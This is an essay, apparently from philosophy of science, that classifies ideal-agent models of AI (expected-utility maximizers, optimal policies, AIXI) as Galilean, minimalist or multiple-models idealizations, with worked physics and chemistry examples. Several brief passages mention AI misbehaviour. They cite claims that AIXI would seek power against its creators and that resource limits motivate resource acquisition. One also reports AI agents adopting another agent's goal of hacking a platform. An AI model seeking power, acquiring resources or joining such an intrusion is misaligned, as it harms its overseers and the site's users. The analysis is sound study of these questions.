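# Ideal-agent models of AI and three kinds of scientific idealization: Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models

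## The ideal-agent models and the false assumptions they make

An ideal-agent model describes an agent as a perfect optimizer of some objective. Much of the theory of artificial intelligence relies on three such models. The expected-utility maximizer, which comes from economics, always takes the action with the best average result, judged by its own beliefs and preferences. The optimal policy comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, and it collects as much reward as its environment allows. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, maximizes the reward it expects in an environment it knows almost nothing about beforehand. Research that uses such models to study agency is called agent theory or agent foundations.

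No real system is any of these ideal agents. AIXI cannot run on any computer, however large, and except on small problems, the other two need more computation than anyone will ever have. The people who use the models know this and still draw conclusions about AI from them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, grant that AIXI is uncomputable but still call it a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use it as an upper bound on how intelligent any machine could be.

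Whether such inferences are justified depends on why the model is false. Philosophers of science distinguish three good reasons for working with a false model: scientists can correct its errors later, it isolates the causes that matter, or it is one of several incompatible models that are informative together. They drew mainly on examples from physics, biology and economics, and no published work seems to classify the models of agent theory in the same way. To classify them, we first need to know what the models are and exactly which of their assumptions are false.

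### Idealization, abstraction and approximation

An idealization is a false assumption that a modeller makes on purpose. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines it as the "intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". The frictionless plane is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists "omniscient and fully rational agents" alongside frictionless planes and point masses.

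An idealization's purpose matters as much as its falsehood. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, calls idealizations "strategic falsehoods" and distinguishes them from errors, lies and hypotheses. Scientists remove an error from a theory when they find that it is false, but they adopt an idealization knowing that it is false, so pointing out its falsity is no objection. Mäki adds that idealizations involve some sort of perfection, often an extreme value such as zero friction, zero transaction costs or an infinitely large population. In agent theory, the extreme value is usually an infinite amount of thinking.

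Abstraction means leaving something out. A model of the solar system that gives the position of each planet over time, and is silent about what the planets are made of, contains no falsehood on that score. It would contain one if it described them as perfect spheres, and in practice it does that too, since most models both omit and distort. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, finds the same mixture in Bayesian decision theory, which describes agents by their degrees of belief and their desires. It omits the rest of an agent's psychology. It also distorts what it keeps, because it gives the agent a precise numerical degree of belief in every proposition whatever. (The border is a matter of some dispute. Several philosophers count it as abstraction when a model neglects a factor that has a real effect, and then an abstraction can be false as well.)

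*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2011) distinguishes approximations from idealizations by what they describe. An approximation is an inexact description of the target system, the real thing one wants to learn about. An idealization introduces a second system to stand in for the target. For example, "The pendulum on the wall has a period of about two seconds" is an approximation, but someone who reasons about that pendulum using another one with a weightless string and a point-sized bob has idealized. Likewise, the statement that a chess program finds the best move nineteen times out of twenty is an approximation, while an argument that relies on a player who never misses the best move uses an idealization. AIXI is clearly an idealization, because it is a fully specified agent in its own right and nobody offers it as a rough description of a chatbot.

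Norton warns that when a modeller reaches the stand-in by pushing some quantity to infinity, the system at the limit can have unexpected or even inconsistent properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Ronald Laymon's condition for carrying conclusions over to real systems, which is that a real system's behaviour must get closer to the behaviour at the limit as the system approaches it. Some physical systems don't meet this condition. Whether AI systems behave more and more like an unlimited reasoner as they get more computation is therefore a substantive question, which calling the reasoner "ideal" does not settle.

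### Two senses of "ideal"

The word "ideal" is also ambiguous. An ideal agent may be a standard, an agent that chooses as agents should choose. It may also be a simplified agent, false in known ways, that helps to explain or predict real ones. Beck and Jahn, in *Normative Models and Their Success*, call these the normative and descriptive roles of formal models, and Roussos notes that the word "idealised" does "double-duty" by covering both.

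The same equations can appear in both normative and descriptive models. Transitivity, for example, is the assumption that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A philosopher may include it in a model because preferences ought to be transitive, while an economist may include it because deviations from it are small enough to neglect. Roussos finds that some economists defend the assumption as a norm while using the model to describe people, and calls this a confusion. Researchers can easily make the same mistake about AI. A proof that a rational agent *ought* to have complete and transitive preferences gives no direct evidence that a particular trained network has them. That conclusion needs a further argument, for instance that competition or training removes agents that violate the norm.

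Philosophers also disagree about how much of the standard theory is normative. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many so-called norms of rationality are mere conveniences, like treating a fluid as incompressible. Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, makes the stronger claim that decision theory describes how an idealized decider actually decides, and is useful because it helps explain real behaviour. On this view, we should not imitate the decider, since much of what it does makes sense only because it differs from us. Others treat even the agent's perfect command of logic as an ideal to aspire to.

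*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "gold standard" for a single agent learning from reward, which is a claim about what would be best. Kim and Lee instead call it a model of powerful goal-driven AI, and so make a claim about what some machines are or will be like. This second claim could be false even if the first is true.

### The expected-utility maximizer

Suppose that an agent's choices lead to outcomes, and write $\Omega$ for the finite set of possible outcomes. A lottery $L$ gives each outcome $\omega$ a probability $L(\omega)$. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of the lottery is the average of those numbers, with the probabilities as weights:

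$$EU(L) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

An expected-utility maximizer picks the lottery with the largest probability-weighted sum of utilities. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 6 and 10, it chooses the middle outcome for certain over a coin flip between the other two, because the coin flip's expected utility is 5.

The classical reason for describing an agent this way is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) states it with four conditions on preferences. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals of preference when the probabilities change slightly. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change the agent's preference between them. If an agent's preferences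 meet all four conditions, there is a function $u$ such that the agent prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ exactly when $L$ has the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem assumes the four conditions, so a separate argument is needed to show whether an advanced AI would come to satisfy them.

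For an agent that acts over many steps, the outcome is a whole trajectory $\tau$: every state of the world, every observation and every action from start to finish. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the next action from everything seen and done so far. Levine writes $Q_\pi(\tau)$ for the probability that the agent's own world-model gives to trajectory $\tau$ under policy $\pi$. The maximizer then follows

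$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\tau} Q_\pi(\tau)\,u(\tau)$$

where $\arg\max$ stands for whichever policy makes the expression largest. Nothing here requires the world-model to be correct. A delivery drone whose map shows a motorway at the customer's address can maximize expected utility flawlessly and set the pizza down in traffic.

### The optimal policy of a Markov decision process

In a Markov decision process the world is always in one of a set of states. The agent sees the state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $R(s,a)$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$. The word "Markov" refers to the fact that these probabilities depend on the present state and action only, so the past can be forgotten. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The best total that the agent can expect from state $s$ onward,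 $V^*(s)$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An optimal policy takes a maximizing action in every state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and all rewards from the 44th step on together carry less than 1% of the total weight.

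Kim and Lee use a more general setting that drops the Markov property and lets both the agent and the environment depend on the entire history. The optimal value is still the highest that any policy achieves in the given environment, and an optimal policy is one that achieves it.

Computers can solve small problems of this kind exactly, but a world described by a hundred yes-or-no facts already has about $10^{30}$ states, each with its own equation. The other difficulty is obtaining $T$ and $R$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts with the simplest case, a deterministic environment that the designer knows completely, and finds the best agent by comparing all possible behaviours. Hutter then comments that this "unrealistic" assumption "has trivialized everything", and removing it leads to AIXI.

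### AIXI

AIXI does not know its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and plans for the highest expected reward under that mixture. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the rule as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \big] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

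Here $k$ is the present step and $m$ is the last one. At each step $i$, the agent takes an action $a_i$ and receives an observation $o_i$ and a reward $r_i$. $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and $q$ is a program with a length of $\ell(q)$ bits.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs that, given the agent's actions, print exactly the observations and rewards in question. Each program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every extra bit of length halves its weight. Programs that disagree with what the agent has already seen are excluded, which is how AIXI learns. The bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs represent planning. The formula takes the best action at each of the agent's own future moves and an average at each of the environment's moves.

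Suppose, for example, that only two programs fit the history so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to 1. The agent has one move left. Action A gives a reward of 0.2 in the first environment, action B gives a reward of 1 in the second, and each gives nothing in the other environment.

| | First environment (3 bits, probability 0.8) | Second environment (5 bits, probability 0.2) | Expected reward |
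|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Action B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |

AIXI takes B, even though it considers that environment less likely, because the reward there is five times as large. If the second program were one bit longer, at 6 bits, the odds would be 8 to 1 and AIXI would take A, which would be worth about 0.18, while B would be worth about 0.11. Program length depends on the programming language, that is, on the choice of $U$, so a one-bit difference is a weak basis for a decision. This choice is often considered irrelevant in the limit, since any universal computer can imitate any other by adding a fixed number of bits to the program, but Genewein and colleagues concede that it may matter in practice.

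With two moves left instead of one, the agent has to plan ahead. If it tries B first, the reward reveals which environment it is in. With probability 0.2 it gets 1 and then 1 again; with probability 0.8 it gets nothing, switches to A and gets 0.2. The expected total is 0.56, compared with 0.52 for starting with A and 0.40 for playing B twice regardless. AIXI has no separate preference for exploration and explores when the information increases its expected total reward.

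AIXI maximizes expected reward only on average over all computable environments, using the program-length weights, so it is not necessarily the best agent in each one. Kim and Lee cite a proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee in every environment that its shortfall from the best possible value will eventually stay below a quarter of the reward scale.

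### Where the models are false

The table sets the three models against six assumptions that no trained AI system meets exactly. "Yes" means that the model needs the assumption.

| Assumption | Expected-utility maximizer | Optimal policy | AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | Yes: exact updating of beliefs and a search through every plan | Yes, outside small problems | Yes: no computer can run it |
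| Logical omniscience | Yes: every logical truth has probability 1 | Yes: all consequences of $T$ and $R$ are available at once | Yes: the output of every program is available |
| A boundary between agent and world | Usually: outcomes are a function of actions | Yes: actions are inputs from outside | Yes: and AIXI is not among its own hypotheses |
| A fixed objective | Yes: $u$ | Yes: $R$ and $\gamma$ | Yes: total reward up to step $m$ |
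| Complete preferences | Yes, as an axiom | Yes: any two totals are comparable numbers | Yes, for the same reason |
| A known environment | No, but it needs definite probabilities | Yes | No, but the environment must be computable |

Logical omniscience concerns what the agent believes, while unlimited computation, which is easily confused with it, concerns the agent's resources. A modeller could in principle relax one assumption and keep the other. A logically omniscient agent is never unsure whether some 400-digit number is prime, since the answer follows from the rules of arithmetic. It can only be unsure about facts that logic alone doesn't determine. Roussos suggests that many philosophers who use Bayesian models tolerate logical omniscience as a side effect. The entailments between propositions are built into the mathematics and are hard to remove.

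The boundary is harder to see because it looks like mere notation. Demski and Garrabrant explain it with a character called Alexei, who plays a video game. Alexei sits outside the game, acts on it through a controller alone, holds the whole of it in mind and never has to think about Alexei. Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she acts on, smaller than that world and made of the same stuff. AIXI is a theory of Alexei. For Emmy, even the phrase "the best action" gives trouble. Suppose she knows herself so well that she is certain she won't do A. Then the probability of A is zero, and the usual formula for how likely a result B would be if she did do A comes out as

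$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which is undefined. For AIXI there is a further twist. Its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI isn't, so a world that contains AIXI is not among the worlds it can consider.

Completeness is perhaps the assumption people most readily accept without noticing. A person choosing between a career in law and one in music may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither after the law firm adds a thousand dollars to its offer. The person isn't indifferent, because then the extra thousand dollars would make them prefer law. A model that assigns a number to every outcome cannot represent this state of mind.

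### How language models are trained

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a piece of text, it produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). During pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers run it over an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probabilities of the tokens that come next. If $r$ is the true distribution of human writing and $s$ is the network's distribution, this lowers the average surprise $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}[-\log s(x)]$, where $x$ is a text. As Levine points out, this quantity is a measure of the distance from $s$ to $r$ plus a constant that the network cannot affect, the unpredictability of human writing. Further stages turn the network into an assistant. Developers train it to follow instructions and give answers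 that people prefer, shape its personality and values, and use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers.

The resulting network satisfies none of the six assumptions exactly. It does a limited amount of arithmetic per token, and it can reason for longer by writing more tokens, but not indefinitely. It makes mistakes in logic and may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which a logically omniscient agent would not do. It runs on machines inside the world it acts on, and nobody gives it a correct description of that world. To the extent that it has preferences, no stage of training forces them to be complete.

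The assumption of a fixed objective needs more care, because training does have a precise objective: surprise in pretraining and reward in reinforcement learning. Levine warns that treating these quantities as the system's utility function is often wrong, especially when the system is used in conditions unlike those of its training. Levine cites Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* and experiments by Lauro Langosco and colleagues on systems that learned a different goal from the intended one. Reward shapes a network during training, but experiments are needed to find out what the trained network pursues, if anything. A system can also take up a goal from outside after training. By Levine's account, in the July 2026 hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents took up another AI agent's goal of breaking into the site, which no human had supplied.

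AIXI is a learning procedure that begins with no data, so Genewein and colleagues hold that it should be compared with a network design together with its training method. They would compare a finished model with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. Compared this way, AIXI and present-day models have more in common than the table suggests. Predicting text well amounts to compressing it well, and on this view pretraining is a resource-limited version of AIXI's ideal prediction. AIXI's other half, explicit planning, is much less evident in these models, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how far reinforcement learning teaches a model to plan implicitly. They think the theory of AIXI offers some arguments that present-day methods could reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but they call those arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

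## Three kinds of idealization and how to tell them apart

A physicist who ignores air resistance and a biologist who assumes an infinitely large population may be idealizing for different reasons. When Michael Weisberg wrote *Three Kinds of Idealization*, philosophers had been offering accounts of idealization for thirty years, with little sign of agreement. Weisberg proposed that these accounts described different activities. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg write in *Idealization* (2014) that idealization is not a unified concept and that each of the three types has its own justification.

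| Kind | What the modeller ultimately wants | Why the falsehood is acceptable | Should it disappear as science advances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galilean | A complete and accurate account of the target system | The accurate problem is too hard to solve at present | Yes, once better mathematics or computers make the accurate problem solvable |
| Minimalist | An account of only the causes that make a difference | The distorted factors make no difference to the phenomenon | No, because restoring the details would obscure the explanation |
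| Multiple-models | Several goals that no single model can meet | Each model does something well that the others do badly | Usually not, as long as the goals conflict |

### Galilean idealization

Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them. He had no vacuum, so he reduced resistance as far as he could and assumed that bodies then fell in nearly the same way as they would in a vacuum. The philosopher Ernan McMullin described this method in 1985.

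Galileo's pendulum law states that the time of a swing is proportional to the square root of the string's length. In modern notation, a pendulum of length $L$ has the period

$$T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. To derive the formula, physicists pretend that the string has no weight and does not stretch, that there is no air, and that the bob swings through a tiny angle. The last assumption matters because the force pulling the bob back is proportional to the sine of the angle, $\sin\theta$, which makes the equation of motion awkward. For tiny angles $\sin\theta$ almost equals $\theta$, and with $\theta$ in its place the equation becomes easy.

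Since $\sin\theta$ is a little smaller than $\theta$, the real force is weaker than the idealized one and the real pendulum is slower. The full equation shows by how much:

$$T = T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \frac{11\,\theta_0^4}{3072} + \cdots\right)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the widest angle of the swing in radians. At 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the first correction is 0.25/16, or 1.6%, and the next adds only 0.02%. A clock designed with the uncorrected formula would lose about 22 minutes a day at that swing.

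McMullin cared where such a correction comes from. Multiplying the formula by 1.016 would fix the slow clock but fail at any other angle, whereas the series above comes from the same mechanics as the original formula. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, read McMullin as asking only that such a correction be possible in principle, because that is enough to show the idealized model was approximately true. They add that the justification for idealizing lapses once the calculation stops being hard. A computer now solves the full pendulum equation in an instant, so anyone who still uses the small-swing formula needs another reason, such as convenience.

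Air resistance is harder to put back into the model. Galileo thought that drag was proportional to speed, and with that assumption physicists can solve the pendulum's equation exactly. But Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, points out that the drag on a real bob also has a part proportional to the square of the speed. The equation then has no exact solution, and the usual method of adding successive corrections fails over long periods because some of the corrections grow without limit. Physicists instead use a method that assumes the size of the swing changes slowly. Wayne argues that this assumption comes from watching pendulums and has no basis in the theory, and that one of McMullin's standard examples is therefore not Galilean.

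This seems too strict, since a computer can solve the equation in small time steps, without assuming anything about the answer, and confirm that the swing shrinks slowly. Luo and Chua (2026) argue more generally in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that philosophers have set the standard for removing an idealization too high. Still, in Wayne's example, a pendulum without drag would swing forever, while even slight drag eventually makes the swing die away, so an effect that is negligible over ten swings can determine what happens over ten thousand. An idealization that accurately predicts an AI system's behaviour over minutes could likewise fail over years.

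### Minimalist idealization

According to Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. The usual explanation is that gas molecules fly about and hit the walls of their container, and in half the space they hit each patch of wall twice as often. Textbook derivations often assume that the molecules never collide with one another, although each molecule in the air of an ordinary room collides with others several billion times a second.

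The assumption that molecules don't collide is harmless, because for every molecule that a collision knocks away from the wall, another collision on average sends one towards it. The derivation therefore doesn't need correcting later. Weisberg's minimalist idealization is the practice of building models that contain only the "core causal factors", which make a difference to whether the phenomenon occurs and to its essential character.

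The philosopher Michael Strevens gives a procedure for finding the factors that make a difference to a phenomenon. One starts with a true description of the causes, detailed enough that the phenomenon follows from it logically, with the steps of the derivation mirroring the causal process. One then deletes a statement or replaces it with a vaguer one. If the phenomenon still follows, the removed detail made no difference. One repeats this until removing any more detail would break the derivation. The factors that remain are the difference-makers.

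An explanation of Boyle's law can leave out the path of each molecule and the chemical identity of the gas. It has to include the motion of the molecules, because without it nothing hits the walls. It also has to include the low density of the gas, because at high densities the molecules' size and mutual attraction affect the pressure and the law fails. Strevens's test therefore also shows where a minimalist explanation stops working.

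A description that has passed the test is merely silent about collisions, whereas the textbook model contains the falsehood that there are none. Strevens thinks the falsehood has a use: setting a factor to zero is a vivid way of telling the reader that it doesn't matter. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, reply that this is only a convenience. They point to a more accurate equation, the virial expansion:

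$$\frac{PV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \cdots$$

$P$, $V$ and $T$ are the pressure, volume and temperature, $N$ is the number of molecules and $k$ is a constant of nature. If the right side is only the 1, the equation is the ideal gas law, which includes Boyle's law. $B$ accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, $C$ for interactions among three, and so on. When the volume is large, the extra terms almost vanish. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the $B$ term is about 0.5%, but in a gas fifty times as dense it is about 25%. We can therefore learn from the equation that the interactions are irrelevant at low density, without assuming anything false. Sullivan and Khalifa add that if the terms had not vanished, the idealized model would have represented the interactions as irrelevant when they weren't.

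Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, argues that the falsehood is more than a convenience. Scientists keep using the ideal gas law when they have more accurate equations, and they explain cooperation with game theory when they could model the genetics. Potochnik thinks they do this because the accurate versions obscure the pattern people want to understand. An account of cooperation that includes the genes of one species no longer shows what that species has in common with bacteria or governments. This dispute about the value of falsehood doesn't change how to check a minimalist model. If restoring a factor changes the result, the modeller was wrong to leave it out.

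Weisberg also counts the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's account of abstraction as minimalist, though Rohwer and Rice doubt that it fits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cartwright allows a modeller to neglect factors that affect the outcome. For example, a model without air, in which a feather falls as fast as a stone, isolates what gravity contributes. Under Strevens's test, an explanation of how feathers fall in a room must include air resistance. We can infer what will happen if the omitted factors make no difference, but otherwise we can infer only a tendency, which other causes may outweigh. The claim that advanced AI systems would "tend" to seek power could be either a prediction of what will happen or a claim about such a tendency.

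### Multiple-models idealization

The ecologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model of a biological population cannot be as general, realistic and precise as possible at once. Generality is the range of systems the model covers. Realism is how faithfully it represents their causes, and precision is how exact its predictions are.

Suppose three ecologists are modelling predators and prey. The first spends years measuring the fish in a single lake and builds a realistic, precise model that does not work for other lakes. The second writes two short equations that give exact curves for predators and prey of any species. They assume, however, that predators' appetite has no limit and that prey would multiply forever without predators. The third represents the causes more faithfully and covers many lakes, but predicts only that more nutrients will mean more predators, not how many more.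 Levins favoured this last strategy, but an ecologist who wants both to understand lakes in general and to set next year's fishing quota needs more than one of these models.

Part of the trade-off is logical, and no advance in science will change it. "This population grows by exactly 3% a year" is true of fewer populations than "this population grows by 1% to 5% a year". Another part comes from human limits. A model that included every cause in every lake would have more quantities than anyone could measure, and nobody could understand its output. Computers may ease these limits, so some reasons for using several models could weaken over time.

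Weisberg defines multiple-models idealization as building several related but incompatible models without expecting a single best one to emerge. Weisberg gives the example of the United States National Weather Service, which used three models with conflicting assumptions because together they gave the best forecasts. The forecasters had only one goal, accuracy, so there can be reason to keep several models even when goals don't conflict.

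Multiple-models idealization differs from the other two kinds because it describes a collection of models. In weather forecasting, for example, each model still has false assumptions, and a forecaster may regard one as a temporary simplification and another as harmless. Agreement among the models can be evidence that a result doesn't depend on any one false assumption, but only if the models' false assumptions differ. Ten models that all assume perfect rationality are no better than one for testing whether a result depends on that assumption.

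### One equation, three uses

Weisberg traces the differences between the kinds to representational ideals, the goals by which modellers judge what a model should include and how accurately it should represent it. Galilean idealizers aim for completeness, an exact representation of everything about the target system. Nobody achieves this, but the goal determines which changes count as progress. Minimalists aim to include only the main causes, so adding a true detail can make their models worse. Some modellers care only about the accuracy of the output, not the mechanism, and others want to cover as many possible systems as they can.

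Because the goals lie outside the mathematics, nobody can read the kind of idealization off an equation. Chemists often treat the bond between two atoms as a spring. The energy needed to stretch a spring by a distance $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, where $k$ is its stiffness, and quantum mechanics then allows the molecule only certain energies:

$$E_n = h\nu\left(n + \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{\mu}}$$

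Here $n$ is a whole number starting from 0, $h$ is Planck's constant, $\nu$ is the frequency of the vibration and $\mu$ is the "reduced mass", which depends on the masses of both atoms. This is the harmonic-oscillator model. It is false because chemical bonds break when stretched far enough, but a spring of this kind never does.

Hydrogen chloride absorbs infrared light when its bond moves from the lowest energy level to the next, a step of 2,886 cm⁻¹. If the bond is modeled as a spring, its energy levels are evenly spaced, so a two-level step should be 5,772 cm⁻¹. The measured figure is 5,668 cm⁻¹, which is 1.8% lower. A chemist who wants an accurate spectrum recovers the measured figure by adding a term that brings the higher levels closer together, as happens in a bond that can break. This use of the spring model is Galilean because the chemist starts with a simplification and then corrects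 it.

Another chemist wants to know why the vibration slows down when deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces ordinary hydrogen. The electrons are the same, so the stiffness is the same, but the reduced mass nearly doubles. The formula predicts that 2,886 will fall to about 2,070, and the measured value is 2,091. This use of the model is minimalist because correcting the shape of the spring would remove most of the 1% error without changing the explanation, which is that a heavier atom on the same spring moves more slowly.

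Chemists also use the same equation in multiple-models idealization. They often treat the molecule as a rigid rod when they calculate how it rotates, and as a spring when they calculate how it vibrates. A bond cannot be both rigid and springy, but each model works well for its own part of the spectrum.

These chemists use the same formula but would need different evidence to defend it. The first needs a correction that works. The second has to show that the explanation still holds after the correction, and chemists who use both pictures need to explain when to trust each one. Switching between these defences in the middle of an argument causes problems. A theorist might excuse an ideal agent's unlimited computation as a first approximation and then, when a critic asks for the second approximation, answer that computational limits are an irrelevant detail. Either defence could be right, but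 evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

### Objections to the taxonomy

Rohwer and Rice think Weisberg's list omits one kind of idealization. Their main example is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Animals of the same species often hold back when they fight, even if they have the weapons to kill. Biologists commonly explained this restraint by its benefit to the species, but Maynard Smith and Price asked whether natural selection acting on individuals could produce it.

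In the game, a Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a Dove threatens but retreats if the other attacks. Suppose the prize is worth 2 points and an injury loses 10. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of the prize or the injury, for an average of −4. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves share the prize and get 1 each. Neither type can take over, because a lone Hawk among Doves gets 2 while they get 1, and a lone Dove among Hawks gets 0 while they average −4. The population is stable when the share of Hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the points lost to an injury, here 20%, because both types then average 0.8. Two Hawks then meet in only one contest out of 25, so most contests end without a serious fight.

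Rohwer and Rice count seven idealizations in the model, among them an infinite population, asexual reproduction, random pairing and the assumption that winning always translates into offspring. They argue that these are not Galilean, because removing them would tie the model to particular species and defeat its purpose. The seven are not a case of multiple-models idealization either, since one model was enough. Rohwer and Rice also deny that the idealizations are minimalist, because the model doesn't aim to represent the actual causes in any population, and the process it describes never occurs in nature. They call this fourth kind hypothetical pattern idealization, which means studying an invented situation to show how a general pattern could arise. Such a model can help to explain real behaviour, even though it is not itself an explanation of that behaviour.

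One might reply that the model does isolate a real cause, selection for individual advantage, but describes it very abstractly. Rohwer and Rice answer that the populations in question are too varied to share a set of core causes, and that the model misdescribes selection even at the abstract level. It is hard to say who is right about Hawks and Doves, but modellers do have the modest aim that Rohwer and Rice describe. Maynard Smith and Price wrote that they were testing whether individual selection could account for restraint "even in theory". Such a model can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Some arguments about ideal agents may also show only that something is possible.

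*Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice 2019) raises a deeper problem for minimalism. Anyone who says that a model gets the important causes right and distorts only the rest must assume that the real system divides into relevant and irrelevant factors, that the model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, and that the accurate parts match the relevant factors. Rice argues that the last two assumptions are false for many of the best scientific models.

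The Hardy-Weinberg law in genetics is one of Rice's cases. If a gene comes in two variants with frequencies $p$ and $q$, the law gives the shares of individuals with two copies of the first, one of each, and two copies of the second as $p^2$, $2pq$ and $q^2$. With frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3, the shares are 49%, 42% and 9%, and they stay the same from one generation to the next. To derive the law, biologists assume an infinite, randomly mating population with no selection, mutation or migration. Rice objects that each of these assumptions distorts something that makes a difference to how real populations evolve. The mathematics also depends on the infinite population and random mating, so a biologist can't remove those assumptions and keep an accurate part of the model.

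Geneticists can, however, work out what happens in a finite population. In the simplest model, chance reduces the expected share of individuals with one copy of each variant by a fraction $1/(2N)$ per generation, where $N$ is the size of the population. For a thousand individuals, that is 0.05% in one generation and about 39% after a thousand generations. Geneticists can therefore isolate the effect of assuming an infinite population, and its size depends on the number of generations. Rice could correctly answer that this is a new model with its own idealizations. A similar reply applies to Rice's other leading case, the ideal gas, since the virial expansion restores the interactions term by term.

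Boiling and freezing suit Rice's argument better. In the standard theory, a sharp change from liquid to gas appears only if the number of particles is infinite, because the functions involved stay smooth for any finite number. A physicist who removes the idealization therefore loses the sharp change that the theory was meant to explain. Rice proposes instead that a model can inform us about a system it misrepresents throughout, if both belong to the same universality class, a set of different systems that behave alike because their differing details don't affect the behaviour.

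Rice's argument leaves open that some models can be split into accurate and distorted parts, but it means that modellers have to demonstrate the split, usually by removing the false assumption and checking what remains. For instance, it would be premature to call AIXI's planning accurate and its unlimited computation a harmless distortion, because an agent that cannot examine every plan may plan in an entirely different way.

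### Four questions for an ideal-agent model

The taxonomy and the objections to it suggest four questions to put to anyone who draws conclusions about real systems from an ideal agent.

1. Is the falsehood meant to be removed? If so, the idealization is Galilean, and there should be some idea of how to remove it. A physicist can write down the next term in the pendulum series. A theorist who calls perfect rationality a first approximation should be able to describe at least the beginning of a second one.

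2. What would removal change? It might improve the numbers and leave the conclusion alone, as with the heavier hydrogen atom, or it might reverse the conclusion. It can also add something new. An agent with unlimited computation has no use for more computers, so limiting its computation gives it a reason to acquire resources that the ideal agent never had.

3. Is one model wanted, or several? If the argument relies on agreement among several models, their false assumptions have to differ. Theorems about many different reward functions still share an assumption if every one of them concerns an optimal policy.

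4. What evidence would show that the justification fails? A Galilean justification fails if the corrections never arrive, or if they keep growing as the model gets more realistic. A minimalist one fails if restoring an omitted factor makes the phenomenon disappear. Reliance on several models fails if the result turns out to depend on a falsehood common to all of them, or if the models disagree on the question at hand and nobody can say which to trust. A model that shows only how something could happen makes a weaker claim, so it survives the discovery that real systems don't behave that way. To defeat it, a critic would have to find a mistake in the derivation or show that the invented situation has too little in common with real ones to matter.

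## Galilean idealization: correcting AIXI one assumption at a time

The article *AIXI* on Arbital, a website where the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others explained AI alignment, calls AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory". It says that AIXI is unrealistic, but that nobody can understand more complicated cases without first picturing the sphere.

A solid ball that rolls down a slope without slipping accelerates at 5/7 of the rate of a block that slides without friction. A physicist can then make the ball hollow, which changes the fraction to 3/5, and add air resistance and a surface that gives a little under the ball's weight. Each change builds on the previous model and brings it closer to a real ball. If AIXI is a Galilean idealization, theorists should likewise be able to remove its false assumptions one at a time, and the corrected agents should come to resemble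 real AI systems.

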